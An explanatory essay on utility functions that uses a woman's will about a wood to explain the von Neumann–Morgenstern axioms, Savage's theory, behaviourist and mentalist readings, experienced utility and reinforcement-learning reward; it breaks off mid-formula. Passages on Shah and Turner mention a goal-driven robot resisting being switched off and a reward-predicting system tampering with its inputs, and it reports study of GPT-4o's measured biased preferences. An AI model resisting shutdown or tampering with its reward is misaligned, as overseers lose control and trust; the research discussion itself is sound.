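# Utility functions and caring about what one cannot experience

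## What is a utility function?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns real numbers to outcomes such that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. An outcome is a description of how the world turns out, as complete as the agent's preferences require, and it may cover all of time, including the time after the agent's death. People who write wills or plant oaks are trying to bring about things they will not live to see, and a decision theorist can analyze their choices with the same arithmetic as a bet. There is an old dispute about whether such people care about the distant result itself or only about the satisfaction they get from thinking of it. The mathematics does not settle this dispute, but it can exactly describe someone who cares about the distant result, and it shows that her preferences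 are coherent.

### Preferences and lotteries

The starting point is preference. To prefer one option to another, in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is to take it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. (Whether a preference is anything over and above a disposition to choose is a separate quarrel.)

Suppose a woman writing her will cares about the condition of a wood she owns a century after her death. She distinguishes three outcomes: the wood is standing (A), half felled (B) or felled (C). She prefers A to B and B to C. These outcomes are posthumous, meaning they differ only in what happens after she dies.

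Her ranking determines only the order of the numbers, so 3, 2 and 1 fit it, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Either set would do if she could pick an outcome, but a will only makes some outcomes more likely than others, so she needs to know how far B lies below A compared with how far C lies below B. In 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed using lotteries to find out. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If the woman must choose between B for certain and a lottery with A and C as its prizes, she takes the lottery when the chance of A is 0.95 and B when it is 0.3. She is indifferent when the chance of A is 0.7 and the chance of C is 0.3. If A gets the number 1 and C gets 0, the lottery's expected value, which is the sum of each prize's number multiplied by its probability, is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since B is as good to her as this lottery, u(B) = 0.7.

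### The four axioms and the theorem

That last step assumed that she values a lottery at its expected utility. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replaced this assumption with four conditions on preferences.

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, she always either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z. Continuity means that if an outcome lies between two others in her ranking, some lottery over the better and the worse is exactly as good to her as the middle one, as with the 0.7 lottery. Independence means that mixing two options with the same chance of the same third thing doesn't change how she ranks the two. For example, if there is a one-in-ten chance that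 the government will take the land for a road, whichever will she signs, that chance should not change which will she prefers.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links these conditions to numbers. For lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

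EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

where p₁ is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome O₁, and so on.

The woman is considering two bequests. She could leave the wood to a conservation trust, which will keep all of it if its money lasts but may have to sell to a timber merchant if it does not. Or she could leave it to her cousin's family, who will probably cut half for the income and look after the rest. She estimates the chances as follows.

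| Bequest | Standing (A) | Half felled (B) | Felled (C) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the trust | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| To the family | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

The sum for the trust is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.67, and the sum for the family is 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.69. The family's sum is slightly higher, so she should leave the wood to them, even though it is three times as likely to survive whole with the trust.

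She can reach the same answer without mentioning utility, and doing so shows where the axioms are used. She finds B exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C, so independence allows her to substitute that lottery for B wherever B occurs. The trust's 0.1 chance of B becomes a further 0.07 chance of A and 0.03 chance of C, for totals of 0.67 and 0.33. The family's 0.7 chance of B becomes a further 0.49 chance of A and 0.21 chance of C, for totals of 0.69 and 0.31. Each will is now a lottery between only the best outcome, A, and the worst, C, so she chooses the one with the higher chance of A, which is the family's. The expected utility of a will is the chance of A in this equivalent lottery.

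The choice of 1 and 0 as the ends of the scale was arbitrary. Any other function that represents the same preferences has the form u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero, just as a Fahrenheit temperature is 1.8 times the Celsius temperature plus 32. Multiplying her utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 12 and 5. The trust then scores 11.7 and the family 11.9, so the order of the wills is the same. A change that only keeps A above B above C can reverse that order. If u(B) is lowered to 0.5 on the original scale, the trust scores 0.65 and the family 0.55. The order switches where u(B) is two-thirds. It also follows that utilities have no absolute size, and that comparing them between people requires further assumptions. Her neighbour might also be indifferent at 0.7 but think all three outcomes fairly trivial, while she finds the felling of the wood horrifying.

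### The dispute over the axioms

The usual defence of these conditions is the money pump. Suppose the woman preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and could choose among three wills, each certain to produce one of these outcomes. If her solicitor charged a small fee for every change, she would pay to move from C to B, then from B to A, then from A to C, and would end up with her first will, having paid three fees. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a dean who plays this trick on a new professor, at $20 a swap. A victim who looked ahead would stop partway, so Gustafsson builds a different sequence of offers in which foresight leads the agent to pay at the first step. He argues along these lines for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he claims to have only something close to a money-pump argument.

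The argument against circular preferences is hard to resist. It is weaker as a defence of completeness, where Gustafsson needs several further principles, including that a choice should depend only on the options still open. Many philosophers think rationality governs the judgements a person makes but does not require her to have one about every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. *There are no coherence theorems* criticises a related defence, the Dutch book argument, in which a bettor whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss. Such arguments constrain beliefs but not preferences.

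A famous counterexample to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, one of a hundred tickets is drawn. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. If tickets 35 to 100 are then changed to pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the chance of $2,500, although the two options still pay the same as each other on every ticket that changed. A common defence of the switch is that it is worse to end up with nothing when one could have had $2,400 for sure. This defence carries over to the wood if people may dislike that kind of risk regardless of what anyone feels, but not if it rests on disappointment, since the woman will not be there to be disappointed.

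### Where experience comes in

The four axioms do not refer to experience. They take a set of outcomes as given and constrain only how the agent's rankings of lotteries over those outcomes relate to one another. Abram Demski's *VNM Theorem* begins its statement of the result with "some set of outcomes" and builds the lotteries from there. The agent does not have to enjoy an outcome, hear of it, or be alive when it happens. The woman's calculation uses only her ranking and her probabilities, and she has both on the day she signs.

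The axioms allow this but do not require it. A man who cared only about his own pleasure could satisfy them just as well. He would be indifferent between A, B and C, and all his utilities would attach to descriptions of how he feels. The theorem gives neither person a reason to change. Nor do the axioms narrow what else might go into the function, which is a large subject of its own.

### Savage's states and consequences

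The woman's probabilities are her own estimates, whereas the rules of a lottery would state them. The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory for this situation. If an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine both a utility function and a probability function. His vocabulary differs from that of many writers on artificial agents, which can mislead readers.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), separates states from consequences. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and the agent is uncertain which state is true. A consequence is what the agent gets, and the utility function applies to consequences. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. In Savage's example, a man must decide what to do with a sixth egg when five good ones are already in the bowl. The two states are that the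 sixth egg is good and that it is rotten. If he breaks it into the bowl, the consequence is a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten.

For the wood, one state might be that timber prices stay low and the trust stays solvent. In that state, the consequence of the bequest to the trust is A. The 0.6 in the table is the total probability of all the states in which the trust keeps the whole wood.

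In agent foundations, the branch of AI theory that studies idealised agents mathematically, writers commonly define a utility function over "world states". These correspond to Savage's consequences, not his states, because they have utilities. A reader who confuses the two will assign the woman's utilities to timber prices rather than to consequences.

Savage's account of consequences is broad enough to include the felling of a wood a century after a person's death. He calls a consequence anything that may happen to the person, and suggests that one might call consequences states of the person. It is not obvious that the felling happens to someone long dead, but his list of what consequences might involve includes the well-being of others and the will of God, and ends with "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned". This broad reading fits his mathematics, since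 the consequences form a set and nothing in the proofs depends on what its members are. Savage also remarks that the theory makes no formal reference to time, and he treats a whole plan for dealing with every contingency as a single decision.

### Three ways of being out of reach

An outcome can be out of an agent's reach because the agent cannot experience it, cannot learn of it or cannot affect it. The woman cannot experience or learn what happens to the wood, but she can affect it through her will. Other cases combine these three limits differently.

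A person can learn of an outcome without experiencing it. If a wood is felled during her lifetime in a country she will never visit, and a friend writes to tell her, she experiences only reading the letter. She can also affect an outcome and never learn of it, even in her own lifetime. A commenter on Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* gives an example. Your best friend is dying, and you may use one of two pills. The first cures him but leaves you convinced for the rest of your life that he is dead. The second lets him die but leaves you convinced that he is well and living far away, with occasional pleasant hallucinated conversations. The commenter presumes that you would choose the first. Whether or not people would, that preference violates none of the axioms. You need a view now about which outcome is better, but you don't need later evidence of which one occurred.

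Being unable to affect an outcome is different, because it does matter in the calculation. Suppose the woman also cares about a wood on an island where her will has no force. The wood has a 0.4 chance of surviving whichever document she signs, and its survival is worth a further 1 to her on the same scale. Both bequests gain 0.4, so the totals become 1.07 and 1.09, and the gap between them is still 0.02. Her concern for the island wood is real and would guide her if she ever gained some influence there, but it makes no difference to this decision, so her solicitor could not detect it from the will.

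It drops out only because the value she sets on one wood does not depend on the fate of the other. Suppose that if the island wood is lost, hers will be the last of its kind, and half of a last wood is worth only 0.5 to her on the scale from felled to standing. The island wood has a 0.6 chance of being lost, so she should now value B at 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58, assuming the fates of the two woods are independent. That is below two-thirds. The trust scores 0.658 and the family 0.606, so she signs for the trust. The risk to the island wood has changed her choice, even though she can do nothing to save it.

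## Does a utility function say anything beyond what an agent would choose?

Economists and philosophers disagree about what the woman's utilities describe. Behaviourists hold that her utility function only summarises what she chooses or would choose, so to say that she cares about the wood after her death is to describe a pattern in her choices. Mentalists hold that it measures how much she wants each outcome, and that this wanting is part of what causes her to sign her will. On this view, the claim that she cares about the wood is about her mind, and her choices are evidence for it.

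The word "utility" makes the dispute harder to follow because it has two meanings. In *Utility* (1991), the philosopher John Broome complained that economists use it both for the numbers that represent a person's preferences and for the person's good, and he recommended keeping only the first use. Behaviourists and mentalists are arguing about utility in the first sense, and neither side has to think that it measures how well a person's life goes.

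### Utility as a summary of choices

Savage based his theory on choice: a person prefers one act to another if, roughly, she would choose it if only those two were available. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2008) took a stricter view in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, attribute three claims to them: that economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices, that two theories are equivalent if they predict the same choices, and that a theory should represent choice behaviour, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

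Suppose that on one theory the woman wants the wood to survive, and on another she wants the comfort of having provided for it. If both theories predict the same choices in every situation, Gul and Pesendorfer see no remaining difference between them. This view is reasonable for some purposes. An economist who wants to know how a tax change will affect bequests of land needs to predict what people will do, but doesn't need to know their motives.

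There is a similar dispute about probabilities. As Elliott (2026) describes it in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, constructivists treat preferences as fundamental and probabilities as a way of representing patterns in them, while realists think probabilities represent a real psychological quantity that helps cause preferences.

### Utility as a state of mind

Dietrich and List think that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. In the same way, economists could use only choices as evidence and still have theories about minds. The phrase "revealed preference" suggests this, since it implies that behaviour reveals something beyond itself.

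Dietrich and List's positive argument relies on how other sciences treat things that nobody can observe directly. Physicists see only the trails that electrons leave in a cloud chamber, but they accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them. The best theories of economic choice require preferences and beliefs, so Dietrich and List argue that economists should provisionally treat these as real too, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories.

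A behaviourist could accept that the theories need something that plays the role of a preference but deny that it is a mental state. Dietrich and List reply that playing this role is at least a sign of being a mental state. Preferences motivate an agent's actions, and beliefs represent the world to the agent. This focus on roles makes their mentalism fairly modest. They set aside what it feels like to have a preference, so their view does not turn utility into a measure of pleasure. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman gives a richer account, on which a preference is a comparative judgement that takes in everything the agent considers relevant. The woman can make such a judgement about the state of a wood in the next century.

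Mentalists can also point out that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Suppose the woman signs for her cousin's family. Using the probabilities in the earlier table, the solicitor can infer that her utility for a half-felled wood is at least two-thirds. But if she privately thinks the trust has only a 0.3 chance of keeping the whole wood and a 0.6 chance of losing all of it, she would sign the same will with any utility above one-sixth.

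Savage's theorem partly answers this, because it derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. But it needs far more preferences than one signature can supply, and it settles on a single pair of probabilities and utilities only within Savage's own theory. Elliott points out that several variants of expected utility theory can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

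### What the advice to maximise expected utility means

The advice "maximise expected utility" means different things on the two readings. On the behaviourist reading, an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms is already following it, because her utility function is whatever function represents those preferences. If her preferences violate the axioms, there is no such function for her to maximise. The advice therefore amounts to making one's preferences satisfy the axioms. An agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should change at least one of these preferences, but the advice does not specify which.

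On the mentalist reading, the advice is more demanding and harder to defend. Suppose strength of desire is a real quantity, and the woman's desire for a half-felled wood is 0.5 on a scale from 0 for a felled wood to 1 for a standing one. She dislikes gambling with the wood, so she is still indifferent between a half-felled wood and a 0.7 chance of a standing one. The function that represents her preferences is therefore unchanged and still favours the family. But the average strength of desire is 0.65 for the trust and 0.55 for the family, so if she followed advice to maximise average strength of desire, she would choose the trust.

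The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives her no reason to maximise expected desire. It guarantees that some function represents her preferences, but not that this function matches the strength of her desires. A mentalist who wants her to maximise expected desire needs a further argument that she should not mind the gamble.

Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, concludes that the mentalist reading is better for describing how people decide, but that decision theory needs the behaviourist reading when it is used to guide how they should decide. People have disputed both parts of this attractive view. According to a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, one objection is that a theory which equates preference with choice gives too little guidance, because it cannot restrict choice in new situations. If the woman has never considered leaving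 the wood to a university, whatever she does when the chance arises will count as her preference.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires should interpret the preferences in their models behaviourally. The woman's love of the wood could then explain why she is disposed to sign a certain will, while "preference" would refer only to the disposition.

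### The triviality objection

If a utility function only summarises behaviour, it may be too easy to find one. Rohin Shah (2018) shows in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that an observer can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. He was writing about whether advanced AI systems must pursue goals, but his construction works for any agent.

One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Its motors might simply run without any plan behind them. Let H be a complete interaction history, the sequence of the robot's actions and observations from the moment someone switches it on until it stops. Now define:

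u(H) = 1 if the robot twitches at every step in H, and u(H) = 0 otherwise.

The robot always twitches, so its expected utility is 1 whatever happens around it. Any behaviour that might include a pause has a lower expected utility, so the robot maximises expected utility perfectly. A utility function can be built in the same way for any other pattern of behaviour, however complicated, by assigning 1 to the histories in which the agent acts as it in fact would and 0 to the rest.

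Shah's own version awards a point for each step at which the agent does what it would in fact do. The agent may not maximise its points if its actions affect how long it runs. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for three steps of constant twitching, but resting on the first step would recharge it enough for five twitches afterwards. The robot would get five points if it rested first, but it twitches straight away and gets three.

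This is also the difference between a robot that twitches and one that wants to twitch. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would protect its battery, and a capable one might try to stop people from switching it off. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) points out that Shah's robot does not want to twitch in this way. Shah agrees that a robot that did would be dangerous.

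The construction also gives the woman a utility function that assigns no value to the wood's survival. This function assigns 1 to every history in which she acts exactly as she in fact would, including signing for the family, and 0 to every other history. It fits her behaviour as well as the function with the values 1, 0.7 and 0. If a utility function only had to fit her behaviour, nothing would make it true that she cared about the wood rather than about her own signature. Even the victim of a money pump can count as maximising utility, if the history in which the victim pays every fee has the highest utility.

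### When the claim has content

One reply is to restrict the utility function to snapshots of the world at a single time. If the robot's twitching leaves the world the same as staying still would, no function of the final snapshot can favour twitching. The robot can then count as a maximiser only if it is indifferent between the two. The money-pump victim cannot count as a maximiser either if she values money and the final snapshot records only her will and her bank balance, because she ends up with the will she started with and less money.

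But this restriction excludes too much. Suppose the woman promised her father that nobody would ever cut down the wood. She may care whether someone cut it down and later replanted it, even if the wood ends up looking the same. Shah accepts that functions over snapshots cannot capture everything of interest, and he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be limited to snapshots.

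Another reply is that a utility function someone has to write down must be fairly simple. Shah therefore expects that an agent with an explicit utility function inside it would usually pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* argues similarly that if it is a good idea for you to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you.

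Simplicity alone is not quite enough, since the utility function "1 if it always twitches" is very short. But it is no shorter than the description "it always twitches", and it predicts nothing more. By contrast, the hypothesis that the woman wants the wood to survive, together with her beliefs, predicts that she will object to a road through the wood and will change her will if she hears that her cousin is in talks with a timber merchant. A trivial function could match all these choices, but only if whoever built it already knew what she would do in each case. The claim that she maximises a particular utility function has content when the function predicts choices that were not used to construct it.

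Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes Shah's wider conclusion and argues that coherence considerations do push agents towards having goals. This claim is about how agents develop, so it can be true even though merely saying that something maximises a utility function rules nothing out.

### What choices cannot reveal

Even a simple utility function can contain parts that no actual choice would reveal. One example is the woman's separate concern for the island wood, which her will could not affect.

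It is also hard to tell whether someone wants an outcome or wants to believe that it holds. Suppose the woman is still alive and pays a warden who always protects the wood and always reports truthfully. The wood is standing exactly when she believes it is, so a utility function about the wood and one about her beliefs recommend the same choices. To separate them, she needs options in which the truth and her belief come apart:

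| Option | Chance the wood stands | Chance she believes it stands |
|---|---|---|
| A strong fence, but little news | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A weak fence, but cheerful reports | 0.5 | 0.9 |

She should choose the strong fence if she cares only about the wood, and the cheerful reports if she cares only about her belief. But in the second case she would also have to forget making the choice, or she would know not to trust the reports. Such options are rare in real life, which is why the example of the dying friend had to use pills that change what a person believes.

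Wills make it especially difficult to tell whether a person wants an outcome or only wants to believe it will happen. Suppose a woman provides in her will for the preservation of a wood. She has the comfort of having provided for it when she signs, and no later news can spoil that comfort after she is dead. She would hire a careful solicitor whether she wanted the wood to survive or only wanted to die believing that it would, so writing a will does not by itself show which she wants.

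Dietrich and List discuss a more ordinary example of the gap between choice and motive, from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No fixed ranking of the apples fits both choices. They could be explained either by a ranking that treats "the medium apple when a larger one was there" as a separate outcome, or by a rule of politeness that he follows.

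Dietrich and List deny that this makes the explanations equivalent, because the explanations may predict different answers when someone asks him for his reasons, and different choices at another table. *How mindless is standard economics really?* goes further and argues that standard economics already has content that no general choice procedure can reveal, and so relies on other evidence.

### Hypothetical choices

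The usual way to fill these gaps is to ask what someone *would* choose. The woman's utility of 0.7 came from such a question, since nobody can offer her a lottery over the state of a wood a century after her death. Savage thought this method lay between watching a person's behaviour and asking how he feels. He considered it a compromise between economy and rigour for a theory meant to predict behaviour, but exactly right for a theory that people use to check whether their own decisions are consistent.

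Hypothetical choices can reveal concerns that real ones miss. One can ask the woman whether she would give up part of her own wood to save the one on the island, or offer her the fence and the reports with the forgetting built in. But she gives up nothing by answering, and she may be wrong about what she would do. The question may also give her something new to care about, since if she imagines saving the island wood herself, she may be partly attracted by the thought of being its rescuer.

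These questions pose some difficulty for the behaviourist. If only actual choices count as evidence, then an agent's answer to a hypothetical question is just something she said. If what she *would* choose also counts, the behaviourist must explain what makes it true that she would choose one way. A mentalist can say that what she wants makes it true. Shah raises a difficulty for both sides. One might define an agent's preferences by how it would choose between two histories if it had a long time to think, but one could apply the same definition to a thermostat or a rock. The objection that a rock cannot choose is fair, but it requires an account of choosing that includes an AI system but excludes a rock.

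Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the method to language models. They wrote about 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility with some random variation around it, so that a larger gap between two averages makes the choice more predictable. Larger language models gave more consistent answers, and in the largest the chance of a circular preference among three outcomes fell below 1%. One set of results implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activations, which is the kind of evidence beyond choice that a mentalist would look for. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in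 *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that preferences measured this way can change with small differences in how a question is presented, and that the apparent ranking of lives by country depended heavily on forcing the model to choose one of the two options.

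## How does utility differ from felt reward?

Behaviourists and mentalists both use "utility" for something other than pleasure, but in 1789 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used it to mean pleasure and pain, the "sovereign masters" of human action. Economists kept this meaning through much of the nineteenth century, then gradually came to use the word for the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions. They infer this weight from her choices. The woman's utility in this later sense is 1 if the wood is standing and 0 if it is felled, but in Bentham's sense the two outcomes are equal for her, assuming she feels nothing after her death.

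### Decision utility and experienced utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, which is the weight of an outcome in a decision, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels. In the paper's example, a patient with severe amnesia owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and they have the same decision utility despite very different experienced utilities.

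Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin reject economists' two reasons for ignoring experienced utility: that feelings can't be measured, and that they don't need to be, because a rational person who wanted to feel good would choose whatever felt best. People can report how they feel from moment to moment, and these reports are fairly orderly. For example, reported pain rises with the strength of an electric shock in a similar way for different people.

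To get from moments to a whole episode, they use an idea that the economist Francis Edgeworth sketched in 1881. Plot a person's pleasure against time, with pain below the zero line, and measure the area:

total experienced utility = ∫ v(f(t)) dt

Here f(t) is how the person feels at time t, and v converts the reported levels into amounts one can add, with v(0) = 0. The formula follows from three conditions. Adding a neutral period leaves the total unchanged. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total for the whole. The total therefore depends only on how long the person spends at each level, not on the order of the moments. The report for each moment must already include any effect of dread or relief on how that moment feels.

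This total has a natural zero, the neutral state, whereas the zero of a decision utility is arbitrary. It also stops growing when experience stops. The woman's comfort in having provided for the wood adds to the total while she is alive, but what happens to the wood after her death adds nothing. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin offer the formula only for cases where a separate value judgement has already made experience the relevant standard, so they do not claim that she should ignore what happens to the wood after she dies.

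Even in those cases it may be hard to apply. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) points out that the measurements must capture everything relevant about how each moment feels, and that the episode must be independent of any others it might be combined with. A wedding would probably fail the second condition, since it affects how people feel during many later episodes.

### Choosing more pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial was the same, plus 30 seconds in which the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied from person to person. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two chose the long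 one, as did 24 of 37 people in a repeat of the experiment.

The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus some more, so a student who wanted as little pain as possible should have chosen the short one. To explain why many chose the long one, the researchers propose that people judge a past episode by roughly averaging its worst and last moments, giving little weight to how long it lasted. Among the 21 students who reported a clear drop in pain during the extra 30 seconds, the average rating fell from 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14. If 8.5 was also the worst moment of both trials, the remembered score is 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45 for the long one. Seventeen of these 21 students chose the long trial, compared with five of the 11 who reported little or no drop.

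Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe the same effect in an experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and these patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the others did.

These results show that choices can be a poor measure of experience, but not that the students wanted anything besides avoiding pain. Most of them said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. One student compared the lengths of the trials and muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." To find out whether people aim at something other than feeling good, researchers have to compare their choices with how they *expect* to feel.

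### Choosing less happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell. One question offered a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night, or a job paying $140,000 with about 6 hours. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average.

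If the disagreements came only from carelessness, they should go in both directions about equally often. For an apple against an orange they did, but for most of the other choices they did not:

| First option or second option | Happier with first, chose second | Happier with second, chose first |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income (Denver) | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income (students) | 23% | 1% |
| Interesting work or a practical career (students) | 35% | 3% |
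| Legacy or income (Denver) | 14% | 2% |
| Legacy or income (students) | 17% | 8% |
| Apple or orange (students) | 3% | 2% |

The figures for students leave out those who expected no difference in happiness.

A sizeable minority of people would choose the option they expect to make them less happy. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status helped explain people's choices, although expected happiness was still the best single predictor. The choices were hypothetical. People asked both what they would choose and what would make them happier may also try to make their answers match, but Benjamin and colleagues found similar results when they put the two questions far apart or asked them of different people.

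The legacy question is the closest to the woman's will, because one of the careers promised impact and fame after death. The answers give little support to the idea that people sacrifice happiness for posthumous results. Among the Denver patients, 26% chose the legacy, and nearly all of them thought it would also make them happier. They may have wanted the posthumous impact itself or looked forward to thinking about it during their lives. Most of those who chose the career they expected to make them less happy chose the money over the legacy.

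The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found a different kind of separation, between "wanting" and "liking" in the brain. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger, stop seeking food and will starve unless fed. Yet they still respond to sugar in their mouths with the facial movements rats normally make when they taste something pleasant. Berridge concluded that dopamine mainly produces the pull towards a reward, not the pleasure of getting it. This pull also differs from decision utility, since a person can feel drawn to a cigarette that she has decided not to smoke.

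### The reward signal in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error. At each step, the system or its training algorithm receives a number called the reward signal. Despite the name, the mathematics does not imply that the system feels anything when the number is high.

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to clear litter from the wood. The robot's policy is the rule that determines how likely it is to take each action in each situation. At first, the robot has a 10% chance of picking up a bottle it sees. When it puts one in the bin, the trainer gives a reward of 1, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise that chance slightly in similar situations, perhaps to 12%. After thousands of adjustments, the robot picks up nearly every bottle. In many such systems, the algorithm uses the reward to change the policy between actions, and the policy never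 receives the reward as an input.

A reward signal gives the reward an agent gets at the present step, whereas a value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a situation onward. For example, a village might hold an occasional festival. Each ordinary day has a reward of 0, with a 1 in 100 chance that preparations can begin the next day. Preparing takes one unpleasant day, with a reward of −1. The festival follows, with a reward of 20, and then ordinary days return. A preparation day has the lowest reward of the three but a high value, because it leads straight to the festival.

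A full cycle takes 102 days on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 a day. The preparation and the festival together earn 19 in two days, whereas two average days would earn about 0.4. A preparation day's value is therefore about 18.6 higher than an ordinary day's.

A utility function differs from both, because its numbers are not signals that the agent receives. Nothing reaches the woman when the wood survives.

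### Does a trained agent want reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained with rewards usually will not end up wanting rewards. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. The litter robot would be one if it preferred pressing the trainer's reward button to clearing the wood.

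Turner argues that reward doesn't automatically create a desire for reward. When the robot bins a bottle, its internal processing is probably about bottles and bins, so the reward strengthens the processing that recognises bottles and moves them to bins. Suppose the robot later works out that pressing the button would make it more likely to press the button again. It has no reason to want this, because training has given it a tendency to clear litter. If it cares about clearing litter, it has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it might turn the robot into one that no longer clears litter.

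Turner argues that training needn't eventually produce systems that aim at reward, even though it selects for systems that get a lot of it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most humans don't aim at that. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If an agent trains in mazes where the exit is always a red door, it could learn to seek exits, doors or red things, and all of these would earn the same reward during training. An agent that seeks exits would behave differently from one that seeks red things only in a different kind of maze, such as one with a blue exit and red objects in the corners.

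Another objection rests on theorems showing that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume very thorough exploration. A person whose learning algorithm met their conditions would travel across the world to take cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. But people can decline to try cocaine, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

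In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, as in the litter example. A system that predicts the reward of each plan and carries out the one with the highest prediction is a reward optimiser by design, and it may tamper with its inputs to get more reward. An agent could also seek reward as a means to something else. If a prisoner knew that her captors would alter her brain whenever she failed a test, she might try hard to pass without caring about the score itself.

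Turner admits that his evidence from humans is mixed. He thinks some people care about reward for its own sake. He also guesses that most people who weren't very hungry would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. So the argument shows that training with rewards need not produce a desire for reward, but how often it does is an empirical question.

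### Can every goal be written as a sum of rewards?

Even if an agent does not want reward, its designer might be able to describe any goal with rewards. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

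On one reading it is trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, observe that if the goal is just for an agent to follow a fixed rule that picks an action for each situation, a designer can give +1 when it follows the rule and −1 when it does not. This reward is much like the twitching robot's utility function and just as uninformative.

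Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, instead treat a goal as a set of preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are interaction histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u over histories. One could then define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step changes u. But this reward might depend on everything that had happened before. For a reward that depends only on the current step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which the researchers call temporal γ-indifference. Together, the five axioms hold exactly when there is a utility function of the form

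u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

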